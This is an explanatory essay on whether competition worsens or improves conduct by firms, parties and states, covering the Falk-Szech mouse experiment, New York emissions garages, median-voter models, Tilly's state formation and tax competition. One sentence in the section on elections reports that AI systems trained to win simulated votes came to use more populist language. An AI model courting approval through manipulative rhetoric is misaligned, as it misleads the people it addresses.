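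He doubts that markets will correct the problem by themselves. Customers may one day pay more for shoes made by adults, but a subcontractor who hires only adults before then will probably go bankrupt. He hopes that competition also drives innovation and growth. People in richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both as shoppers and through law enforcement, and he thinks their moral views become less tribal. He concludes that competition probably improves conduct in the long run.

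One link in this reply has experimental support. Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that income growth raised the share of socially responsible purchases. This does not show that decades of growth outweigh the pressure on costs. Even if they do, the benefit is spread across a whole economy over a long period, so it does little to help the shoemaker who has to set his prices this year.

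### Mice and markets

Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known experiment on this question in Bonn in 2012 and published it the next year as *Morals and Markets*. Participants could take money or save the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. The mice were left over from research, and the laboratories would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved some.

Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes an experiment by Falk and Szech on whether people would let a mouse die for money. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 or less. In a second group, a seller who had charge of a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this group, 72% of sellers would accept €10 or less. In a third group, with seven buyers and nine sellers trading together, the figure was 76%. For goods with no moral weight, trading made little difference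 compared with deciding alone. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, think the labels should be swapped. A shopper who chooses between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and doesn't haggle. The people who decided alone were in the same position, so on this reading people behaved better in the condition that represents a typical market.

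Breyer and Weimann also object to the measure. They argue that what matters morally is the share of mice that died, which was almost the same when people decided alone (45.9%) as when two people bargained (47.7%). Falk and Szech's answer is that both bargainers had to agree, so if each were as likely to be willing as someone deciding alone, only about 21% of the mice should have died. But Breyer and Weimann point out that this figure is too low, because the two need not split the €20 equally. Someone who wants €14 can still make a deal with someone who will take €6. The fair benchmark is the share of random pairs whose lowest acceptable prices add up to €20 or less. It must be above 21%, but if it is well below 47.7%, the result still supports Falk and Szech.

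The third and most damaging objection was that the bargainers differed from the people who decided alone in several ways at once. They shared responsibility with someone else, and they played ten rounds, of which only one, drawn at random, would count. Any of these differences could have changed their behaviour.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested the effects of bargaining and repetition separately. Participants in Zurich could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, or leave it and have the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained over the split, and others stated which splits they would accept. Half of each group decided once and half decided ten times. The table shows the proportion who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

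| | One decision | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No bargaining** | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| **Bargaining** | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing the top left figure with 74.5% reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But nearly all of the difference comes from repetition (moving across the table), which lowered people's standards with or without a market. Adding a market (moving down the table) made hardly any difference.

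Part of the reason is that Falk and Szech classed people by the lowest price they accepted in any of the ten rounds, so a single lapse could determine how someone was classed. About 40% of those who decided ten times without bargaining named the same price every time, and they behaved no worse than people who decided once. Most of the others kept to a higher standard in some rounds but not in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good deed in one round may have made people feel free to take the money in another.

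With about a hundred people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of bargaining. The gap between 69.4% and 74.5% is consistent with anything from a small improvement to a worsening of about 17 points. The finding about repetition also matters for firms, because a manager faces the same temptation every week. But a civil servant does too, so the finding isn't an argument against markets in particular.

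### Forty-five experiments on one question

Arguments about the mice were about details of the experimental design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested how much such details matter. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, received 95 designs, and ran 45 of them, chosen at random, at the same time. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments, about 400 to each.

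The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles, reported their own scores, and were paid 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, so they could gain more by lying. In another, people worked at a dull task and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 at the task won £10. A third offered only symbolic medals as prizes and then let people pay a little to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

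Across the pooled experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse. When the organisers analysed every design in the same way, the effect was −0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. The effect was −0.085 when they used each team's own planned analysis. An effect of this size means that if half of people would exceed a given level of honesty without competition, about 47% would exceed it with competition.

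The results varied widely across the 45 designs. Seven gave reasonably clear evidence of harm, two of improvement, and the other 36 of neither. Some of this variation is chance, but Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects also differ between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran one design could expect a result anywhere between −0.477 and 0.308. A single striking experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

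The small average effect may also be an overestimate. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher showed no clear sign of harm when pooled separately. In four designs, people dropped out at noticeably different rates with and without competition. Excluding those four, the estimate for the other 41 is −0.066.

Shleifer's argument implies that competition should do more harm where bad behaviour helps a person win. Bad behaviour helped in 26 of the 45 designs, and Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those and the rest, though they had too few designs to detect a modest one. The participants were playing against strangers online for small sums, so nobody's livelihood depended on the result and no firm could go bankrupt. In terms of the Price equation, such experiments can measure how people change their own conduct but not how careless firms outgrow careful ones.

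### Car inspections

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage that passes them may keep their repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

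Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other sites from 2007 to 2010. They counted each site's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra rival raised a site's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by about 0.09 points after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since 93% of cars passed, each extra rival led a site to pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

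A higher pass rate doesn't prove cheating, and the best evidence for it comes from a difference in how the rules treated older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. The test allowed cars from 1996 to 2000 two incomplete checks and newer cars only one, so erasing the codes worked more easily on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and hardly changed that of the newer ones. Honest repairs or better service would not explain why the effect nearly disappeared starting with model year 2001.

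Nearby rivals did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages reacted about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did. They had few loyal customers and couldn't offer an introductory discount, and about three quarters of them closed within two years. This fits the idea that firms with the least slack are the first to yield to competitive pressure.

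Bennett and colleagues also looked at sites that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company. These sites have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby but fell by about 0.8 points for each one. That helps to rule out the explanation that areas with many garages have cleaner cars or better-informed mechanics. But a fall that large suggests that fleets in these areas differ from other fleets in ways the study could not adjust for, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

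Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently, far more than one extra rival accounts for.

Bennett and colleagues describe related findings in other industries. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Bond issuers pay for the ratings and prefer high ones. Jason Snyder, who also worked on the garage study, found that competing liver-transplant centres put patients in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Because the centres all reacted to one another, their efforts largely cancelled out, as the grocers' longer hours did, and the livers went to much the same patients as if every centre had been honest.

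### Hospitals and banks

From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors in England bought hospital care for their patients, and hospitals competed for these contracts on price as well as quality. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that where hospitals faced more competition, death rates after heart attacks rose and waiting times fell. Buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates, and hospitals seem to have saved money on the parts of care that buyers couldn't easily judge.

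In 2006 the government brought competition back, with fixed prices and more choice for patients. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they did not, before and after the change. In the areas with more hospitals within reach, patients became less likely to die, had shorter hospital stays and cost no more to treat. The comparison assumes that death rates in the two kinds of area would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can check directly.

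New York's garages also had fixed prices, so fixed prices can't be the whole explanation. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else their customers care about. Patients want to survive, so hospitals that attract them by keeping people alive are also doing what everyone else wants. Garages compete for drivers who want their cars to pass the emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver uses.

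In banking, competition weakened bias against women in promotions. Shleifer's argument follows Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination, which treats prejudice as something an employer pays for. A bank manager who promotes men over better-qualified women gives up some profit, as does the shoemaker who refuses to hire children, and competition makes both choices harder to afford.

Sandra Black and Philip Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, studied American banks after states lifted rules that had protected them from competitors. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, so a woman who had earned 60 cents for every dollar a man earned would afterwards have earned about 66. Women's share of managerial jobs also rose. Much of the gain in equality came from lower pay for men. Whether that counts as better conduct depends on how much weight one gives to fairness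 between men and women and how much to bank employees' pay.

A study covering a wider range of misconduct also concludes that competition deters it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, which describes the study, firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety, have lower injury rates, and tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. The injury rates are the most persuasive evidence because they measure harm directly, whereas a bonus for social goals may change little. Counts of misconduct leave out whatever nobody has discovered, so they are least informative about hidden cheating like that in the garages.

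### What buyers can see and reward

In the cases that turned out well, the people choosing between firms could at least roughly judge the quality that mattered, and had a reason to want it. The English hospitals of the 1990s didn't meet the first condition, because buyers couldn't easily see which hospitals had higher death rates. The garages didn't meet the second, because drivers wanted lenient garages and could already tell which ones were lenient. More information would only have helped them find those garages faster.

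When the harm falls on outsiders, much depends on whether buyers care about them. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) set up laboratory markets in which sellers could offer a cheap product that cost a third person money or a more expensive one that did not. In Switzerland, many buyers kept paying extra for the harmless product. It survived even when sellers faced more competition or buyers had less information, so visibility may matter less than the hospital evidence suggests. But people showed less concern for the third person in these markets than when making a similar choice outside a market.

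The harmful product took a larger share of the market in China than in Switzerland, although outside the market, participants in China showed as much concern for others as those in Switzerland. In an interview with the University of Zurich, Bartling describes a later experiment in which participants discussed the harm before they traded. The fair product's share rose in both countries, reaching nearly 50% in China, the same as in Switzerland without discussion. Bartling thinks talking gave people a clearer idea of what others considered acceptable.

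If buyers don't care, ethical conduct depends on sellers' own principles. Shleifer expects sellers to abandon those principles as their margins shrink. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, are more hopeful. In their model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their conduct by its consequences, so they warn against condemning markets wholesale. But they add that competition may lower the standards of the most ethical suppliers and of non-profit organisations, and that both may need protection. A shoemaker who refuses to hire children when all his competitors do is probably one of those most ethical suppliers.

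## What does competition do to parties and states?

Voters choose between parties much as shoppers choose between shops, except that the winner's policy also applies to the people who voted against it. Rivalry between states can be harsher, since a state that loses badly enough may cease to exist. Governments of all sizes also compete for firms and investors, who can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms.

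### Two parties and the voter in the middle

The standard model of party competition began with the economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 work, which was mainly about where shops choose to locate. Anthony Downs developed the political version in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In his model, parties want only to win, and they adopt whatever policy will get them the most votes.

In a hypothetical town, seven voters disagree about how much each household should pay every year for parks. Their preferred amounts are €10, €20, €30, €40, €60, €90 and €100, and each votes for the party whose proposal is nearer to their own. Party A proposes €20 and party B €90. The halfway point is €55, so A gets the four voters below it and wins. At the next election B lowers its proposal to €50, which moves the halfway point to €35. The €40 voter switches to B, and B wins by four votes to three.

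A then proposes €40, and B cannot beat it. If B proposes more, A wins the €40 voter and the three who want less, and if B proposes less, A wins the €40 voter and the three who want more. B's best option is to propose €40 too and hope to win the tie.

The €40 voter is the median voter, because as many people want less than €40 as want more. Both parties end up offering exactly what she wants, even if neither cares about her or about parks, much as the baker serves his customers for the sake of his own income. The result is also Pareto efficient, because any other sum would leave somebody worse off. It also minimizes the total gap between the policy and the voters' wishes, at €190. Choosing the average of their wishes, €50, would leave a total gap of €200.

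However, votes do not record how strongly people feel. If the €100 voter has three small children and no garden, she may care ten times as much about parks as anyone else, but the parties will still settle on €40. The model also leaves out whether voters have thought about the matter, so it shows only that competition can satisfy their present wants.

Competition serves customers less well in Hotelling's model of shops than it serves voters in Downs's model of parties. If customers are spread evenly along a street one kilometre long, two shops that charge the same price will both move to the middle, and the average customer will walk 250 metres. If each shop stood a quarter of the way in from its own end, they would still divide the customers equally, but the average walk would be 125 metres. Shoppers benefit from having shops in two different places, but voters can't benefit from two different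 policies in the same way, because they share a single outcome, such as a town's parks budget.

The median result depends on several assumptions:

- The whole dispute lies along one line, and everyone prefers a policy nearer to their own favourite.
- Everybody votes, and votes for the nearer party.
- There are two parties, and no third can enter.
- Parties care only about winning and know where the voters stand.
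- The winner does what it promised.

A third party can move the town's parks policy away from what most voters prefer. If A and B both propose €40 and a newcomer proposes €60, the newcomer gets the three voters who want the highest amounts, while A and B split the other four. The newcomer wins with three votes, although four of the seven voters prefer €40.

The first assumption fails whenever parties can aim benefits at particular groups. Suppose three equal groups of voters are dividing €90. A party that offers €45 each to the first and second groups loses to one that offers the second €60 and the third €30. That party loses to one that offers the first group €30 and the third €60, which loses to the original offer. Any offer can be beaten by another, so the parties have no middle position to converge on.

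Real parties also want things besides office. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler tested this in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004) by comparing US House districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Republican had barely won. These districts have similar voters, so Downs's model implies that their representatives should vote similarly in Congress, but they voted very differently. A party's strength in a district also had almost no effect on how its representative voted. American voters were mostly choosing between two fixed positions, and competition did little to bring them closer together.

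### Close elections, crowded elections

Competition between parties can still matter even when convergence is weak. A party that can't lose has little reason to please anyone outside its ranks, and the United States has had many such parties. Republicans dominated Vermont for over a century. Democrats held a near monopoly in much of the South from about 1900 to the mid-1960s, after literacy tests and poll taxes had kept most black citizens and many poor white citizens from voting.

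*Political Competition, Policy and Growth* (Besley, Persson and Sturm, 2010) models a state in which most voters are loyal to a party for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as its position on race. The rest are swing voters who want growth. A party in office can instead pursue a policy that slows growth but enriches its own members. If one party has a large enough surplus of loyal voters, it wins whatever it does, so it chooses the policy that enriches its members. Once its lead shrinks enough that it needs the swing voters, it has to offer them some growth. When the parties are almost level, the effect of still more competition is unclear, because the weaker party now has a real chance of winning and can also favor its own members to some extent.

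To test this, they measured how far the Democrats' average share in statewide races was from 50%. A shift from an 80–20 split to an even one is associated with a fall in state taxes of about one percentage point of residents' income (the average is 5.7%) and a rise of about 1.5 points in the share of state spending that goes to capital projects such as roads (the average is 14.5%). The largest changes typically come once the leading party's share drops below 75%, roughly as the model predicts. Incomes also grew faster in more competitive states.

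Causation could run the other way, if good policies attract opposition candidates or bad ones drive voters to them. Besley and his co-authors therefore used the Voting Rights Act of 1965, a federal law that ended literacy tests for voters and helped to end poll taxes. Party competition in the South rose steeply afterwards, and the cause was the federal law rather than state budgets. The effects estimated this way are larger, about 1.4 points for taxes and 2.5 for capital spending. But the Act also changed who could vote, the South was changing in many other ways at the time, and these estimates don't account for a separate trend in the South. Simpler comparisons that do account for one, and comparisons among northern states alone, also show effects in the same direction for taxes and capital spending.

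This does not settle whether people were better off. More competitive states were also more likely to have right-to-work laws, which business groups support and unions oppose. These laws forbid employers and unions to make union membership a condition of a job. A family that depends on a public school may not welcome lower taxes either. Besley and colleagues acknowledge that growth has winners and losers, and that total welfare could rise or fall.

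Competition in their data means a close race between two parties, but it can also mean a large number of parties, which may work against the general interest. *A Drawback Of Electoral Competition* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2005) presents a model in which each party courts a narrower group of voters as the number of parties grows, and favours for those groups displace policies that would benefit nearly everyone.

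For example, suppose a town of 1,000 voters has €1 million, which it can either hand out or spend on a water system worth €2,500 to each voter. If there are two parties and one promises the water system, the other would have to offer at least 501 people more than €2,500 each to win. That would cost over €1.25 million, which the town doesn't have. If there are five parties, and four promise the water system and split its supporters evenly, the fifth can win with 201 votes by offering 201 people almost €5,000 each. They accept, the other 799 get nothing, and the town gives up benefits worth €2.5 million to distribute €1 million.

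Lizzeri and Persico see this as a possible reason to limit the number of parties. Their argument is about efficiency, though, and a voter who shares neither large party's views has other reasons to want a third. Coalition governments may also restore some of the lost projects, since parties that govern together have to please more people than any one of them does alone.

Elections affect how politicians use their limited time. A senator can work on something almost everyone wants, such as better hospitals for veterans, or on something that splits the country, such as abortion. Work on the hospitals may do more good, but every senator favours good hospitals, so voters learn much less about a senator's views from that work than from a speech on abortion. If voters want a representative who shares their views, the senator has a reason to give the speech and neglect the hospitals.

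Elliott Ash, Massimo Morelli and Richard Van Weelden made this argument in *Elections and Divisiveness* (2017) and tested it on speeches in Congress. Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of them face election every two years. They spent more of their speaking time on divisive issues when their own election was near. House members spent more time on these issues when the local press covered them more closely. AI systems trained to win simulated votes have also come to use more populist language.

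Speeches take little effort, so a senator who talks about abortion may still work to improve hospitals. More surprisingly, press coverage made politicians' signals more valuable and so encouraged more signalling, whereas better information seems to have helped English hospitals compete on patient survival. Voters could see the speeches, but could not easily see what politicians might have achieved by spending the same hours on other work.

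### How war selected states

A party that loses an election can try again in a few years, but a medieval duchy that lost a war might cease to exist. Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, according to the sociologist Charles Tilly, who summed up his explanation as "war made the state, and the state made war".

Tilly's fullest account is *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). A ruler who wants to defeat his neighbours, or just survive them, needs soldiers, and he has to pay and feed them. So he sends officials to count people, assess land and collect taxes. Local lords who used to collect taxes for him kept much of the money, and over time he replaces them with his own staff. The tax offices remain when the war ends, and in Tilly's account this leads to a modern state that almost nobody set out to create. Rulers who fail to build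 such offices lose territory to those who succeed.

Taxpayers resisted by hiding their grain, rioting or moving their money abroad, and rulers found it cheaper to bargain with them. The bargains produced assemblies, courts and, much later, rights that most citizens now value. Tilly did not think the rulers meant well, and compared them to racketeers, who sell protection against dangers that they partly create.

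Military strength doesn't fully explain why territorial states with a single ruler prevailed. Around 1300 they had two strong rivals, city-states and city-leagues. City-states such as Venice had borders but often no clear chain of command within them. City-leagues such as the Hansa, an association of trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas, had neither fixed borders nor a clear sovereign. Both prospered from the growth of long-distance trade but had fallen behind territorial states by about 1650.

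Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, attributes the decline of the territorial state's rivals, such as the Hansa, to problems of cooperation. A king with undisputed authority could stop towns from leaving common costs to others, and could gradually impose a single coinage and a single set of weights and measures, which made trade cheaper and helped pay for war. A king could also make believable promises to foreigners. If the Hansa signed a treaty, the other side could not be sure that its envoys spoke for every town or that the towns would comply. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with states like their own. Merchants and towns noticed this and either moved their allegiance to a territorial state or copied how one worked.

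In terms of the Price equation, Spruyt describes both selection, in which some forms of government lost ground, and conversion, in which some people inside them switched. Existing states also preferred others of their kind, which gave territorial states an advantage that had little to do with how well they governed. Spruyt explains only why territorial states beat the alternatives available at the time, and does not suggest that they arose because they were the best solution for the people in them.

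### Did war make rulers centralise?

Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, question a central step in Tilly's argument, that war makes rulers extract more from their territory. They argue that a ruler always has rivals at home, so he should already be taking as much as he can. A foreign threat makes him want more money but doesn't make it easier to get.

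Their model compares two ways to draw income from a province. The province has resources D, and the ruler is strong enough to claim a share t of them. He can leave collection to a local lord, who passes on only a fraction m of what he owes, so the ruler receives mtD. Or he can send his own officials and collect the full tD, less a fixed cost d for staff, garrisons and roads. Direct rule pays better when

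(1 − m)tD > d.

The left side is what the lord would have kept. If D is 100, t is one half and m is 0.7, the lord keeps 15 of the 50 he owes and the ruler gets 35. If direct rule costs 25, it leaves the ruler only 25 of the 50, so the ruler keeps the lord in place. If a dangerous neighbour then makes control over the province's foreign policy worth an extra 10, the ruler gains that 10 under either arrangement, so the comparison doesn't change. But if better roads cut the cost of direct rule to 10, it leaves the ruler 40, and the ruler removes the lord.

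War plays a smaller part in the model. A province that fears conquest has less to gain by holding out for independence, so it gives in more readily to a ruler who already wants direct control. Where direct control isn't worthwhile, war produces bigger empires that remain loosely governed.

Butcher and Griffiths compare two states that came under similar military pressure in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The Oyo Empire, in what is now Nigeria, had no wheeled transport or packhorses. Caravans in the nearby Asante Empire covered eight to ten miles a day at best. Oyo relied largely on tribute, failed to centralise its taxes and eventually collapsed. Mysore, in the more densely settled and commercial south of India, replaced its intermediaries with officials who answered to the capital. Butcher and Griffiths offer the comparison only as a check that the theory is plausible,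 and two cases can't establish whether it is correct.

A defender of Tilly could reasonably reply that people who fear an invasion may agree to taxes they would resist in peacetime, in which case the ruler was not already taking all he could get. Butcher and Griffiths accept that rivalry could drive centralisation if it made subjects more willing to pay, but their model leaves this out because it sets the ruler's share by the odds of a fight between him and the province.

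Rivalry may also make direct rule cheaper by speeding up the adoption of new technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how fast nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, including railways and the telephone, over about two centuries. Most countries import most of their technology, and people who profit from the old methods usually lobby against it, as canal owners might oppose railways. A government may well give in to them when it feels safe, but fear of its neighbours gives it a reason to overrule them. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among more states than when a few held most of it. If rivalry helped to bring the railways, and railways made distant provinces cheaper to govern, then war could have built states roughly as Tilly thought, but less directly.

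The study draws on more than 90,000 observations, but they all come from one international system. Power has become markedly more or less concentrated only a few times in two hundred years, and much else changed each time. Milner and Solstad show that shifts in concentration came before changes in technology adoption, and that governments that promoted technology were worried about rising competition. This evidence makes coincidence less likely, although the effect can't be tested by experiment.

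Faster adoption can serve people very well or very badly. The telephone and the tractor have been useful to almost everyone. But Milner and Solstad also quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that his country had ten years to catch up with the advanced economies: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Over the next two years the Soviet state took grain from the countryside to feed its cities and pay for foreign machinery, and millions of peasants starved.

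### When strong states treat people well

*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) offers a general account of why rivalry between states sometimes helps ordinary people and sometimes harms them. It argues that competition favours whichever kind of state is most effective, and that technology largely decides which kind that is. The most effective kind has treated its people well only in some periods. Under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people" (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people might lose influence to AI). A new technology can therefore look beneficial and still reduce well-being if it gives an advantage to states that share wealth and power less equally.

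The mass army is a good test of the idea. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways allowed states to move and supply far larger armies, and that precise modern weapons later made such armies less useful. A state that needs millions of soldiers and munitions workers has reasons to keep them healthy, literate and reasonably loyal. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women in 1918, after four years of total war. A state's reasons for treating its citizens well would weaken if it no longer needed their labour.

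Mass armies did not always bring freedom. Stalin's Soviet Union and Hitler's Germany fielded some of the largest in history and treated millions of their own people as expendable. Technology may favour one type of state without determining which state wins, and effectiveness is hard to judge except by who won. If a theorist calls every survivor effective, the claim that competition selects effective states becomes true by definition. To avoid this, the theorist would have to say beforehand which kind of state a given technology should favour. The railway case comes fairly close to doing so, because it links a specific invention to army size, not just to victory.

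How strongly competition still selects states is also in doubt. In *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that if war eliminates weak states, the world's smallest countries should have disappeared first. Yet their number grew after 1945 as colonies became independent. Nauru has about 12,000 people and no army, and Liechtenstein disbanded its army in 1868. Larger neighbours could easily occupy either but leave them alone.

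Tilly's account can still hold if selection was strong before 1900 and has since weakened. Conquest is now illegal, small countries can import goods they could never make, and powerful states have usually opposed attempts to annex a whole country, as they did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that restraints on conquest can fail. Many of today's states also never had to outcompete local rivals. Spruyt notes in *War, Trade and State Formation* that the European kind of state first displaced its competitors in Europe and was then transplanted to the rest of the world.

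States that face little risk of conquest have resources to spare, and some spend them on things with no military use. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has spent the money on schools and clinics, among other things. But leaders can feel competitive pressure long before their country's survival is in danger. Most of the governments in Milner and Solstad's data were not about to lose their independence, but they worried about losing influence or having to give way in the next dispute.

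### Races to the bottom and to the top

Governments that don't fear invasion still compete for employers and investors. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, describes two camps among scholars of American federalism. One expects states to adopt steadily worse laws to please powerful constituencies, while the other expects laws to keep improving because states have to attract people who could live or do business elsewhere.

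The best-known example of an upward race is the California effect, named by the political scientist David Vogel. California has long had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Other states have been free to copy those limits, and several have, so carmakers often found it simpler to build cleaner cars for everyone.

Whether a carmaker meets a strict state's standard everywhere depends on the size of that state's market and the cost of complying. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year in the strict state and 900,000 elsewhere, a cleaner exhaust system costs $50 a car, and adding a second production line costs $60 million a year. Fitting the system to the other 900,000 cars costs $45 million, so the firm builds one clean model. It may then lobby for the strict rule everywhere so that its rivals bear the same cost. If the system cost $100 a car, the firm would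 save money by running two lines, and drivers elsewhere would get the dirtier model.

A carmaker can't escape California's rules by moving its factory to Texas, because the rules apply to every new car sold in California. To avoid them, it would have to stop selling cars there. Rules about products differ in this way from rules about how or where a firm works. If a country tightens its factory inspections, they apply only to factories inside its borders, so a firm can avoid them by moving its factory abroad.

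Rules of the second kind show some signs of a downward race. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati found in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013) that when other countries' labour standards fell, a country tended to lower its own. The pattern was stronger in enforcement than in the laws themselves. Weak enforcement suits a government that wants to attract factories without openly reducing protections for workers. By contrast, David Wheeler's *Racing to the Bottom?* (2001) found that air had become cleaner in the big cities of China, Brazil and Mexico, which were receiving most of the foreign investment in developing countries. Residents could see and smell the smoke, and as they grew richer they demanded less of it.

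The California effect also depends on the federal government's permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking that permission for three of the state's vehicle rules, and California sued. One of the rules would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

### Corporate tax

A multinational can move profit to a low-tax country more easily than it can move a factory. It can assign its patents to a subsidiary there and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them, so the profit is recorded there. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

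Small countries have the most to gain from low corporate tax rates. Suppose a small country taxes €1 billion of profits at 25% and collects €250 million. It cuts its rate to 10%, and firms shift €9 billion of profits there from larger countries that also charge 25%. The small country now collects €1 billion, four times as much as before, while the larger countries lose €2.25 billion. Total tax falls by €1.5 billion, which goes to the firms' owners. An agreement to keep rates at 25% would make the small country worse off, so it has no reason to sign.

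The average statutory corporate tax rate across the countries and territories that the OECD tracks fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s. Competition appears to explain much of the fall. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s and found that when others cut their rates by one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. They attributed much of the decline in that period to the relaxation of controls on moving capital abroad.

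But rates never approached zero in most countries, and they had largely stopped falling by the early 2020s. Britain raised its main rate from 19% to 25% in 2023. Competition did lower rates, but it didn't leave governments short of revenue. Corporate taxes supplied about an eighth of the average government's tax income in 2000 and about a sixth two decades later, partly because profits grew and partly because governments closed exemptions when they cut rates. Some economists would welcome a little more tax competition, since a government that can't raise taxes at will has to spend more carefully. Others answer that the burden shifts to workers and shoppers, who can't avoid tax by moving to Bermuda on paper as companies can.

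In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Ireland, whose rate was 12.5%, held out until the others dropped the words "at least" from "at least 15%". The tax is designed to work even if a haven refuses to take part. When a company pays 5% on €100 million of profit in a haven, the country where it has its headquarters can collect the missing €10 million. If that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays 15% either way, so the haven might as well raise its own rate and keep the money, as several have done. Part of the profit that comes from real factories and staff is exempt, which leaves governments some room to compete for those.

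The European Union, Britain and Japan, among others, began to apply the tax in 2024. The United States had supported the agreement under President Biden, but Congress never adopted it, and President Trump rejected it on his first day back in office. Republicans in Congress then proposed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American firms. They dropped it in June 2025, when the other members of the G7 group of large economies agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules. The wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. American companies still owe any minimum tax that a haven charges on local profits, and the United States has a separate minimum tax on foreign earnings. But other governments can no longer top up what those companies pay to 15%, and European companies that compete with them now have a reason to ask for the same treatment.

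## How have social theorists explained the same pattern?

Governments that compete for companies that can relocate may end up with lower taxes than they would like. Karl Marx described a similar pressure on English factory owners in 1867. Social theorists since then have explained in different ways why organisations do things that few people in them want. Some blame competition, others blame too little competition, and others think competition matters less than it seems to.

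### Pressure on the owner

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx starts by asking why most mill owners fought every limit on working hours. Working people to exhaustion shortens their lives, and somebody has to bear the cost of raising their replacements. Mill owners as a group therefore ought to have favoured a shorter day, much as the owner of a machine avoids wearing it out.

Marx finds the answer in a passage about American slavery. Planters had a reason to keep slaves healthy while replacements were expensive. Once traders could supply people from Virginia and Kentucky, planters further south made more money by working slaves to death. Marx writes that Ireland and the farming districts supplied the English mills with replacement workers in the same way. This weakens one of Scott Alexander's four restraints, that cruelty stops when it is no longer profitable, because even extreme cruelty can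 be profitable when replacements are cheap.

This case has the same structure as the polluted lake. Suppose a hundred mills recruit from the same villages. One mill earns an extra £500 a year by working people long hours, but this wears out workers who cost £1,000 to replace. All hundred mills share that cost equally through higher wages, so the mill gains £500 and pays only £10. Marx concludes that an owner's good or ill will makes little difference, because competition confronts him with "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist".

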